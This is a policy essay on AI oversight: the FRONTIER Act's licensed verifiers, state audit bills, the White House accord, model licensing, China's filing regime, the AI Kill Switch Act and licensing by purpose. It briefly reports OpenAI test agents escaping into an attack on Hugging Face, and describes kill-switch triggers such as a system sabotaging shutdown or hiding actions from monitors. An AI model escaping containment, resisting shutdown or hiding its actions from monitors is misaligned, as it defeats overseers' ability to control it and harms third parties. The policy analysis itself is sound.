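Under the bill, applicants for a verifier's licence would submit a plan with the benchmarks, metrics and methods they intend to use, and the Under Secretary would decide whether the plan was adequate. Private organisations would therefore propose how to weigh benefits, and developers would choose among the approved methods. The people who bear the risk or hope for the benefits have no formal role. The sponsors may have mentioned benefits only to avoid demanding zero risk, a standard no useful technology could meet. Even so, a verifier would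 have to put some value on benefits before signing a report.

### What happens when a developer fails

A developer that receives a critical report has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will do, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough. The penalties, up to $1 million per violation per day, cover failures such as not hiring a verifier or denying it access. They don't directly cover a developer that answers on time but declines to follow the advice. The bill leaves the question of when a correction becomes compulsory to later regulations.

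If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and violations could cost up to $10 million a day. The Secretary could pause one model on evidence about that model, whereas the 2023 letter sought to pause every developer above a threshold, but both approaches require someone to recognise the danger in time.

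Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promoted the idea of licensed verifiers, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to push companies to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. This seems right, because a verifier might warn for a year that a developer's test environments leak, and under the bill the government could not use its strongest power until the leak threatened a disaster.

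Fathom also praised the bill for making verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes. That accountability comes almost entirely from the licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate protection, unless the verifier had found the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection from lawsuits, few organisations might be willing to take the work, since one mistake could bankrupt them. But this much protection would leave victims with little recourse against a verifier that was merely careless.

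Supporters value the bill's flexibility. King, in *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best*, argued for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law, because capabilities and good practice keep changing. Licensing avoids the delays that the European standards faced. It also moves the hardest choices, including how to score cheating and what counts as a benefit, from legislators and committees to the verifiers' plans.

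Critics doubted that there would be enough verifiers or a strong enough supervisor. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* compared the scheme to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months, so that the shortage works like a ban. The sponsors anticipated part of this problem and required the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on how many verifiers there are and how independent they are from the industry. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes a related criticism about the supervisor. An earlier draft would have given oversight to an existing Commerce Department centre, with $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).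 The July bill instead creates the post of Under Secretary in a single line among its definitions.

Amuse on X reported that Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, thought third-party audits alone were not enough and preferred a mandatory government review of the most advanced models. Government reviewers would not depend on developers for contracts, but they could come under political pressure and would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts. Gottheimer's proposal also leaves open how to measure benefit, since civil servants have no better way to do so than private verifiers.

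### Illinois, California and the White House accord

*A view from DC*, from an association of privacy professionals (IAPP), describes independent third-party audits as the main feature that distinguishes Illinois's SB 315 from the California and New York laws, and notes that the federal draft built on it. The Illinois audit appears to resemble the annual federal one, in which a developer hires an outsider to check whether it follows its own framework. Such an audit can show that a developer has broken its commitments, but it doesn't test whether those commitments are strong enough.

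A 2025 version of California's SB 813, a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries. Developers would have chosen their certifier, and each certifier would have proposed its own standards for the state to approve. The legal protection would have encouraged developers to take part, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. If a certifier wrongly approved a developer, an injured person would have had more trouble winning compensation.

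AB 1405, as Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan proposed it in 2025, would require auditors to enrol with the state before doing audits that state law requires, and would let the public report misconduct. The bill did not choose auditors for companies or set audit criteria, which would come from the law requiring each audit. A register helps people find out who is auditing whom and makes it harder for a discredited auditor to start again unnoticed.

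On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarised its contents as internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company would monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and chemical threats, have an internal team check those controls, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports.

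The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord as having an outside auditor assess whether a company's controls "are operating as intended". The company decides what is intended, so an alarm it had set to ignore most attacks would be operating as intended when it ignored them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single method of testing, and that the companies will meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The auditors' reports go to the board committee, and none of the four commitments requires the reports to be published.

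Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, asked who would audit the AI auditors. In her Fortune article *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), she called the problem a giant loophole in the accord. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so she would gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but her question is fair. The accord lets companies choose their auditors and, unlike the FRONTIER Act, has no licence that anyone could take away.

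| Instrument | Who picks the auditor | Who sets the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | The developer | The developer, above federal minimum requirements |
| FRONTIER Act, verification | The developer, from licensed organisations | Congress in general terms; verifiers propose the methods and the Under Secretary approves them |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer, apparently | The developer, apparently, through its own framework |
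| California's SB 813 (2025 version) | The developer, from approved bodies | The certifying body, with state approval |
| California's AB 1405 (2025 proposal) | Left to other laws, but the auditor must enrol | Left to other laws |
| White House accord | The company | The company, with shared practices to follow |

Every one of these proposals that specifies who chooses the auditor leaves the choice to the developer. Only the FRONTIER Act would give its verifiers a criterion that mentions benefit.

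### The federal bill at the end of 2026

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The draft met resistance from the start, mainly because it would have blocked some state laws. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that the Democratic leaders of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Obernolte and Trahan then split it into separate bills, and the safety provisions went mainly to the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

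After the attack on Hugging Face, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, wanted to add rules on containing models and have the committee amend and vote on the bill in September, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). That month, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed no action since the bill's introduction. By then Obernolte, who called it "a frustratingly slow process," was hoping for a hearing in November and a vote of the full House in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

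Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which changed the bill's prospects. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) listed the bill, which had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, alongside several competing proposals, including a ban on superintelligence and a requirement that developers be able to shut down their systems. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cited a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

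Trahan's proposal to let stricter state laws stand would gain Democratic votes but remove the bill's main appeal to Republicans and companies that want one national rule. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, too few to override a presidential veto without Republican help. The National Law Review's *Beltway Buzz, December 4, 2026* (2026) reported that Congress had returned for a final three weeks before the new members take over. Unless both chambers pass the bill in that time, it lapses, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in January, after the Illinois audit duty has taken effect.

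## Licences to develop or release a model

A licensing system gives a public authority the power from the start to stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model, whereas an auditor can only report the danger. Altman asked the US Senate for such an authority in May 2023, and by September Microsoft, two senators and a group of researchers had made their own proposals. Neither the United States nor the European Union required licences for frontier models by the end of 2026. China came closest, with a review that public chatbots must pass before launch.

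### Licensing the firm, the model, the training or the release

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, distinguish licensing from registration. Under licensing, the activity is unlawful without a licence, and the authority reviews the application first and can refuse it. Under registration, a company mainly files information so that the government can keep watch. New York's disclosure statement for frontier developers is closer to registration. A scheme called registration can still be licensing in practice. For example, American pesticide makers "register" their products, but the Environmental Protection Agency weighs each product's costs and benefits before approving it.

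A licence can cover a firm or an activity. A licensed bank can open accounts without further permission, but a drug company needs approval for each new drug. Licensing AI developers as firms would require fewer decisions and let officials examine how each company is run and how it protects its models. But a well-run company can still produce a dangerous model, and officials would catch that only by reviewing each model.

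The authority can also require permission for training, for release, or for both. Drug regulation mostly covers release. Anderljung and colleagues argued that this might not be enough for frontier AI, because thieves can take a model before release, companies use unreleased models internally, and companies may never release some models, using them instead to develop other products. The attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test at OpenAI, so a licence required only for release would not have covered it. A training licence would have covered it, but officials would have to grant that licence before the model existed, so they could judge only the company's precautions and plans.

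### One application from start to finish

The procedure described here combines conditions from several proposals, and no country runs all of it. The applicant is a company that wants to build the vaccine assistant.

Before training starts, the company tells the agency how much computing power it will use, where, and for what. Officials check its defences against theft, its register of safety incidents and its assessment of the planned model's risks. Anderljung and colleagues suggested all three as conditions for a development licence. The agency then permits training on condition that the company tests the model partway through and reports any sign that it can predict pathogens that evade vaccines.

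When training ends, the company applies to release the model. It submits its own test results and those of outside experts. The agency can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions, such as identity checks on users and a ban on publishing the weights. In this case it grants a two-year approval with both conditions.

Four months later, the company retrains the assistant on new flu data. Guha and colleagues point out that regulators must decide when an update is large enough to need a new licence. If every update needs one, the assistant's flu data will go out of date. If none does, the company could get a weak model approved and then turn it into a strong one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has the same problem with medical software, has tried letting manufacturers describe expected changes in advance, so that the first approval covers them. This would work for flu data,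 which the company knew it would need, but not for an ability that nobody expected.

Slow reviews would make the problem worse. The FDA took a median of 2.8 years to review drug applications between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 the median for standard drugs was 10.1 months, though researchers found that the faster decisions may have relied on weaker evidence. If a developer submits *λ* versions a month and each review takes *W* months, the average number of versions under review is

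*L* = *λW*

If a developer produces a new version every two months and review takes ten months, the public would be using a version five updates old, without the latest safety fixes (*L* = 0.5 versions per month × 10 months = 5).

At renewal, the company has to report what went wrong and how people used the model, and the agency can tighten or relax the conditions. If the company ignored attackers who got past its identity checks, the agency could suspend or revoke the licence. Revocation works for a model that runs on the company's own servers, but honest laboratories would lose a tool in the middle of their work. Revocation would accomplish very little if the company had already published the weights.

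### The proposals of 2023

Licensing had majority support in early polls. Anderljung and colleagues cite an American poll from January 2022 in which 52% supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, as the FDA does with drugs, and an April 2023 survey in which 70% did. The four main proposals differed in how many companies they would affect.

| Proposal | What needs a licence | Who grants it | Main conditions |
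|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's testimony (May) | Efforts above a certain scale of capabilities | A new agency | Compliance with safety standards |
| Microsoft's blueprint (May) | Highly capable models and the data centres that host them | A new agency | Safety and security requirements |
| Anderljung and colleagues (July) | Wide release of frontier models, and possibly their training | Left open | Safety standards; for training, also protection against theft and an early risk assessment |
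| Blumenthal-Hawley framework (September) | Sophisticated general-purpose models and models for high-risk uses | An independent oversight body | Risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting |

Altman's proposal was the shortest and the vaguest. It would have required a licence above "a certain scale of capabilities", which no existing test could measure, and it left the standards to the new agency. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, called it "two-thirds of the right idea" in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). He wanted the agency and the standards without the licence, so that the rules would apply to everyone who offers AI.

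Microsoft also wanted data centres to be licensed. In his Senate testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, its president, Brad Smith (2023), called for "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical systems such as the power grid. He compared them to the brakes that cities require in lifts to catch the car if the cable fails. This AI would run only in licensed data centres, whose operators could step in if the brake inside the software failed. Operators would also have to know who their customers were, as banks do. A second brake in the data centre is a sensible idea, but Microsoft is one of the largest operators of such data centres, so other companies would have had to buy a licensed service from it or its few competitors.

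The senators' framework had the widest coverage. According to AGORA's text of the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), it covered models as sophisticated as GPT-4 and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, so a small model could have needed a licence. The oversight body could audit applicants, state attorneys general might share the power to enforce the rules, and staff would have faced strict conflict-of-interest rules. The senators referred to both registering and licensing companies but did not specify how much officials would review, which would determine the burden on a small company.

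A separate bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have licensed only "dominant" platforms, based on their number of users and sales. Guha and colleagues objected that a company can change the whole industry before it has many customers, pointing out that OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT.

Anderljung and colleagues wrote the most about licensing and were the most cautious about it. They thought it was justified only for the riskiest activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other forms of regulation looked inadequate, and that applying it to the systems of 2023 might be excessive. Before strict enforcement, they wanted governments to invest in standards and tests, recruit experts and set up a process for updating the requirements. They also suggested subsidies to help smaller developers cover the costs.

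The evidence of possible harm was much stronger by 2026. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The testing needed to run a licensing system improved more slowly. If a regulator refused a licence because of one of METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company could fairly argue that another estimate was just as good.

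### China's security assessment and filing

China's interim measures of 2023 require providers of public generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. In practice this includes most public chatbots. The company tests its model and submits the results to the regulator's provincial office, and officials there and in Beijing can examine the model before adding it to a public list. The regulator announced that 302 services had completed the process by the end of 2024.

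Officially this is a filing system, but a public chatbot that needs to file cannot lawfully open until it completes the process, so the system works much like a licence for release. The tests are also more specific than anything in the American proposals. A technical document that the standards committee TC260 published in early 2024 specifies a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The second limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses almost everything.

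The system covers much less than a frontier licence would. Companies do not need to file a model they use only internally or for research, so an accident like OpenAI's could happen before any review. Officials mainly check for forbidden content, starting with material that threatens the state or the socialist system. Forbidden topics are far easier to list than the signs that a model will escape from a test.

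China's experience weakens the claim that review before release must cripple an industry. Chinese open models trail the American leaders, but not by much, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. China's experience also shows the danger of giving this power to a government that wants to control what people read, because a licensing authority enforces whatever criteria it has, and China's first criterion is political.

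### Drugs, banks, aircraft and pathogens

Anderljung and colleagues compared frontier AI with several industries that already need licences. Each comparison fits a different part of the problem.

Drug approval suits products with a known purpose. A company tests a drug against a particular disease, and the regulator weighs its benefits to patients against its side effects. The hospital's scan reader is such a product, and the FDA already regulates software of this kind as medical devices. Guha and colleagues report that the FDA had approved more than 500 devices that use AI by October 2022, the first of them in 1995. A general-purpose model has no single purpose to test against. Engineers can design crash tests because they know what a typical crash looks like, but nobody knows all the uses of a model when its developer finishes training it.

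The FDA does much more than grant permission, according to a comparison by the AI Now Institute, an American research group on AI policy. It approves the design of manufacturers' studies, inspects factories, requires further studies after approval, orders recalls and can ban a medical device that is too dangerous. Makers of drugs and devices must report serious unexpected reactions within 15 days. AI Now found similar duties to test and report in the American AI proposals it examined, and some powers to revoke a licence, but no regulator with the power to ban a particular class of AI systems. Copying only the FDA's approval step would leave out much of what makes the agency effective.

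Bank licensing is a good analogy for licensing a developer as an institution. In the EU, a bank needs authorisation to operate, and the authorities can withdraw it. Officials supervise how the bank is run but do not approve each loan. A similar licence for AI developers could cover a company's security and its internal use of unreleased models, including agents that its own staff run. Regulators would learn less from it about what any particular model can do.

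Licensing AI models at the testing stage is comparable to certifying experimental aircraft. In the United States, makers need a special certificate before flying a prototype and must follow restrictions, because it can kill people long before anyone sells it. AI agents can also cause harm during testing if their test environment has a route to the internet. Inspectors can keep a prototype away from crowded areas, but a test environment may have a route out that nobody knows about.

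The US Federal Select Agent Program, which covers dangerous pathogens and toxins, may be the closest precedent for regulating a model's weights. Most people who possess, use or transfer a listed agent must register, pass a security assessment and accept inspections, even if they never sell anything. Officials could treat the vaccine assistant's weights in the same way. But a thief could copy the weights as fast as the file transfers, without the laboratory needed to grow a stolen virus.

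Wheeler added radio to the list as a warning. The FCC oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves. They exist partly because two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, so not everyone can use it. AI models do not interfere with each other in this way, so scarcity is no reason to limit how many companies may build them, and the case for an AI licence has to rest on danger alone.

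### Objections and replies

Critics say that licences protect the companies that already have them. Guha and colleagues cite a study that found bringing a new drug to market cost a median of $985 million, and fear that expensive approvals would leave AI to a few large companies. That figure includes the research itself, so it overstates the cost of getting permission. A high threshold would also exempt small companies, and anyone who can train a model above it can probably afford lawyers. The objection is stronger when it concerns delay, because a company with a licensed model would keep selling it while a new competitor waited for approval.

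A licence also keeps competitors out, which makes it worth more to the industry than most rules and gives holders a reason to influence the regulator. Wheeler saw this at the FCC, where broadcasting licences were supposed to promote fairness, competition and a variety of voices, but the industry persuaded the government to weaken or drop many of those expectations. Anderljung and colleagues proposed rotating officials between roles and reviewing the rules regularly, using independent experts. These measures would help against personal ties but would do less about companies being the only source of information on their own models.

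Governments might not find enough people who understand frontier AI to run a licensing system. Guha and colleagues doubt that a single AI agency could match the expertise of existing regulators, such as the FDA's knowledge of medical software. One solution would be for those regulators to approve products in their own fields, while a small specialist body licensed only frontier developers. That body would receive few applications at first, because few companies currently train frontier models. The number would grow as training became cheaper, unless the government kept raising the threshold for needing a licence.

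Others argue that nobody could enforce a licence. The FCC uses vehicles that trace radio signals to help it close unlicensed stations, and Wheeler recalls one that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. He expects "pirate AI" to be just as easy to set up, because people can download and modify free models. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in their June 2023 essay *Licensing Is Neither Feasible nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* that falling costs would defeat any attempt to restrict powerful models to a few organisations. They also thought that concentrating AI in a few companies would create new risks, since a flaw in one widely used model would affect everyone who relied on it. They preferred to strengthen the defences of the targets of attacks.

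The pirate comparison doesn't apply to the first model of its kind, which needs thousands of chips and months of training. Anderljung and colleagues found that other developers commonly reproduced or improved on new results within one to two years. Researchers took two years to publish an open equivalent of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and DeepMind matched OpenAI's GPT-3 in about seven months. An effective licence requirement would therefore delay a dangerous ability by months or a few years in the country that imposed it. It could not stop a foreign laboratory from training a model, though the government could keep that model off the domestic market.

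Guha and colleagues also question whether licences would address the right danger. In 2010 the creation of a cell with a synthetic genome raised fears that amateurs would build viruses at home, but this did not happen. They suggest that controlling laboratories and materials might do more against biological weapons than restricting models that repeat what is already in libraries. Anderljung and colleagues agreed that companies that make DNA should screen their orders. This argument against licensing is weaker for hacking, which needs no special materials. Since July 2026 it has also been hard to argue that models add little to the danger of hacking.

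The hardest conflict is over open-weight models. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, responded to Anderljung and colleagues in his July 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argued that a model is more like a general-purpose computer than a finished product. No developer can guarantee that every use will be safe, he wrote, so governments should regulate the uses instead. He feared that licensing would give the few companies and governments with full access to the strongest models enormous power over everyone else. Guha and colleagues add that outsiders find faults in open models that the developers missed.

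Anderljung and colleagues accepted that open models can be a public good, since they lower costs and let academics hold developers to account. They compared restricting release to the way security researchers keep a flaw secret until the affected company has fixed it. That suggests a temporary limit, but a software flaw stops being dangerous once users install the fix, while a model that helps design pathogens may stay dangerous. An agency would probably refuse permission that it could never withdraw, so requiring a licence for release would come close to banning open-weight models above the threshold. Whether that is acceptable depends mostly on how high the threshold is. If it covered only models that could help cause a catastrophe, Howard's fear about concentrated power would remain, but researchers and small companies would still have many weaker open models.

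### From a testing bill to a kill switch

Blumenthal and Hawley followed up in 2025 with a testing bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Biometric Update reported that the bill would require the Energy Department to start a testing programme within 90 days. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and nobody could release a covered model, even as open weights, without complying. Violators would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

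This is nearly a licence, but developers can avoid the release ban by taking part in the programme, and the reported terms set no score that a model must reach, so a developer could release a model even after a terrible result. The department would have 360 days to propose a permanent system, which could include licensing, and would also have to develop options for extreme cases, "including potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The senators followed the order that Anderljung and colleagues had recommended, collecting evidence first and deciding on licences later. Daniel Ho, one of Guha's co-authors, thought testing before release was important but insufficient, and wanted developers to report problems that appeared afterwards. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

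The White House came closer to a licence for a few weeks in 2026. After previews of Mythos raised fears about hacking, officials considered an executive order requiring government clearance before certain frontier models could be released. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, publicly compared the idea to an FDA review, according to the National Law Review. Tom's Hardware reported that an early unsigned draft would have made the scheme mandatory.

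Trump abandoned a draft in May, then signed a voluntary version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. Earlier drafts would have given the government 90 days with a model instead of 30, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. David Sacks, an investor and adviser to Trump on AI, had lobbied against the draft. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reported that he called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases. He also expected the order to apply only to models with a clear jump in hacking ability.

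The executive order was weaker than the draft but stronger than the administration's earlier policy. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) emphasised the change from the earlier policy. The same day, OpenAI called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models before release. The Decoder thought this reflected both real concern and business interest, since large companies could afford the reviews and cheap Chinese models might lose access to the American market.

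The order also shows how politics could affect a licence. Government officials would help choose the "trusted partners" who get early access to a model, and the order includes no criteria for choosing them, according to Mondaq. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, warned in an interview that officials could use such powers against companies in conflict with the administration. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which stopped defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued. With a mandatory licence, officials could stop a company from selling to anyone. Licensing officials would need protection from the president as well as from the industry. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), on how to strengthen the order, called for verifiable evidence instead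 of faith in institutions.

The AI Kill Switch Act includes a power to stop models but no power to approve them. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

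Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the act would let the Homeland Security secretary issue an emergency order if, for example, a system sabotaged a shutdown instruction, hid its actions from monitors, or caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended behaviour. The order would have to be proportionate to the danger, so the government might first limit access or disable one ability. The company would carry out the order, and officials could check compliance through audits and inspections. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) gives the fines as up to $2 million a day, and $20 million for defying an emergency order.

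The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. It applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, are offered to outside users and earn the company at least $500 million a year. OpenAI's agents ran on experimental models, and an unreleased model has no outside users or revenue. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also argued in Reason that officials were unlikely to be able to solve such intrusions quickly, and that companies might meet the minimum requirements and stop competing on safety. His first criticism is plausible for an attack that lasts minutes, but it matters less for one that lasts days, as when a company knows its agents are loose but hesitates to shut down a profitable service.

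### Whether a licensing authority would consider benefit

Almost all the American proposals would have officials consider only danger. The FDA moves faster on some drugs whose benefits outweigh their risks, but AI Now's comparison lists no equivalent in the AI bills, which sort systems by area of use, computing power or market power. The oversight body in the Blumenthal-Hawley framework would report on AI's economic effects, including on jobs, but the framework does not make licences depend on them. Smith asked the senators to pay more attention to AI's opportunities, especially better government services, but did not suggest making them a condition of a licence. Under the Kill Switch Act, companies might have to move customers to a backup or an earlier version, which would protect people who depend on a system regardless of how much good it does.

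China's measures encourage providers to produce positive and healthy content, but the state decides what counts as healthy. The American order of June 2026 comes closest to specifying who should benefit. Trusted partners would get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, and a separate clearinghouse would help protect rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities from attacks. Without criteria for choosing partners, however, a large bank could get access before a rural hospital.

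An authority that considers only risk will tend to refuse too many licences. People will blame the authority if it approves the vaccine assistant and someone uses the model to start an epidemic, but if a refusal delays a vaccine by three years, those who die waiting will probably never know why. A duty to count benefits would correct this, but officials would be no better able than an auditor to measure the good a general-purpose model does. They could license each purpose separately, which would take far more decisions, or leave the model's benefits to whoever regulates the products built on it.

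An authority could also use licence conditions to secure benefits, without estimating how much good a model does overall. It could require the company to give approved laboratories working on diseases of poor countries free access to the vaccine assistant before allowing its sale. Officials could check compliance as easily as they check identity controls. Broadcasters once accepted similar public duties in return for using the airwaves, and Wheeler's account of how those duties eroded suggests that the company would try to weaken the condition as soon as it had its licence.

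## Permission before use or liability after harm

A licence to release a model does not settle whether a particular use of it is good. The hospital's scan reader, the AI companion and a program that picks out people to refuse insurance could all run on the same licensed model. An agency can judge each use before anyone puts a system to that purpose, or a court can judge it after someone has come to harm.

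### Unlawful until justified

Two legal scholars, Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, proposed that high-risk AI should be unlawful until its provider has satisfied a public authority that it meets five requirements. They took their idea of high risk from the draft EU AI Act, which covered AI in regulated products such as cars and medical devices, and AI that affects people in areas such as hiring, education, policing and migration. A licence would therefore depend on what a system is for, not on how much computing power its makers used. The requirements can be put roughly like this:

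- security: the system does not expose people to cyberattacks or physical danger;
- non-discrimination: it does not treat people worse because of characteristics such as race or sex;
- accuracy: its data are correct and its results are good enough for the purpose;
- correctability: people can challenge its decisions and get mistakes put right;
- appropriateness: the purpose is legitimate, and this system is a proportionate way to achieve it.

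Malgieri and Pasquale do not define appropriateness separately, but the rules they borrow from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, indicate what they mean. A company may collect only the data its purpose requires, and it may not freely reuse them for another purpose. An employer looking for the best candidate does not need to know an applicant's religion or plans for children, so hiring software that uses such facts is inappropriate, even if it accurately predicts who will stay in the job.

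The provider would have to justify its system, which means showing that its results are right by some outside standard. Explaining why the system reached a result would not be enough. A bank could fully explain that its software refused a loan because of the applicant's postcode and still have no justification for using postcodes.

The proposal also reverses the burden of proof. Normally a company may sell a system until someone shows that it breaks the law. Under the proposal, the company would first have to show that the system complies. For example, if nobody has tested the scan reader on images from old scanners, clinics can normally use it on such images until someone finds that it misses tumours. The proposal would keep it out of those clinics until its maker had run the test.

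In *From Transparency to Justification* (2022), Malgieri and Pasquale had already outlined the procedure. A developer would assess the risk of its own system and certify the result. If the assessed risk was high, it would apply for approval to a strict authority, such as a data protection agency. Because companies would decide for themselves whether they needed to apply, the authority would have to check some of the systems they had rated as harmless. In the later paper, they suggested starting with the largest companies' most troubling practices, such as systems that affect more than a million people. They would give smaller companies lighter duties but not a full exemption, because a start-up that scores students can also do serious harm.

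### Two applicants with the same software

The clearest example of licensing by purpose concerns Parkinson's disease. Researchers used machine learning to detect tremors too slight for a human observer to see in the mouse movements of people who had searched Bing heavily for information about the disease. Malgieri and Pasquale would license healthcare providers to infer Parkinson's from such data so they could offer early diagnosis and support. They would refuse a license to anyone who meant to use the inference to discriminate, or who could not show a personal or public health reason for making it. Researchers could still publish the general finding.

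The two applicants' software could be identical, with the same error rate. Suppose it scans 100,000 users, of whom 500 have the disease. It flags 400 of those 500, and wrongly flags 2% of the other 99,500, which is 1,990 people. Only about one in six of the 2,390 people flagged is ill. If a doctor uses the software, a false alarm leads to an unnecessary examination. An insurer that refused everyone flagged would turn away 1,990 healthy people, along with 400 who need cover more than most. The agency therefore cannot decide whether the software is accurate enough until it knows what the software is for.

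An insurer that wanted to discriminate would probably describe its system as a wellness programme when applying for permission. Malgieri and Pasquale would partly prevent this by barring a firm from making health inferences about a person unless it has a reasonable method of improving that person's health. Officials can check for such a method by asking what happens to the people flagged and who treats them. The test is weaker against a company that owns both clinics and an insurance business.

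Malgieri and Pasquale's other example is face recognition, which many ethicists want to ban. They would allow its most valuable uses, such as a specialised database of terrorists' faces or the early detection of infection clusters, but would refuse to license it for ticketing speeding drivers or finding benefit fraud. They compare those uses to killing a fly with a sledgehammer. An appropriate use here is a proportionate one. Speed cameras can already read number plates, so scanning drivers' faces would add little while exposing everyone on the road to identification.

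Cameras installed to find terrorists can be used for other purposes at little extra cost, so an agency would have to keep checking which searches the police ran. Italy has gone further with a decree in force since 30 September 2026. According to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*, police need prior authorisation from a judicial authority for biometric identification, including face recognition. They may use it only for a limited time and with databases made for the purpose, and they must delete results obtained unlawfully.

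American credit law already distinguishes uses in a similar way. Lenders may not base a credit score on race, sex, marital status or the receipt of public assistance. They may use scores to decide on loans, but California, Hawaii and Massachusetts ban the use of scores in car insurance, and many states keep employers from using them. But these laws name forbidden uses and leave the rest legal, which requires much less work from officials than approving each use.

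### The argument for deciding in advance

Malgieri and Pasquale's conclusion depends on four claims:

1. Money cannot make up for some of the harm that AI does.
2. People harmed by AI often cannot find out, or prove, what happened.
3. Stopping a system after people have come to depend on it does harm too.
4. An agency can tell acceptable purposes from unacceptable ones in advance.

Money cannot replace a life, which is a reason to require permission before using AI systems whose errors could kill. But many errors by high-risk systems can be reversed, since a bank can reconsider a loan and a school can mark an exam again. The argument therefore supports prior permission for fewer uses than the AI Act's high-risk list covers.

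The difficulty of proof is the strongest part of the case for licensing. Someone refused insurance is unlikely to suspect that the way they moved a mouse was the reason. Asking people to consent does not help much because, as Malgieri and Pasquale point out, a person with a job and a family cannot check what thousands of companies do with their data. But a court can place the burden of proof on the company, so the difficulty of proof supports reversing the burden as much as it supports licensing. Licensing is clearly better only when victims never suspect anything and so never sue.

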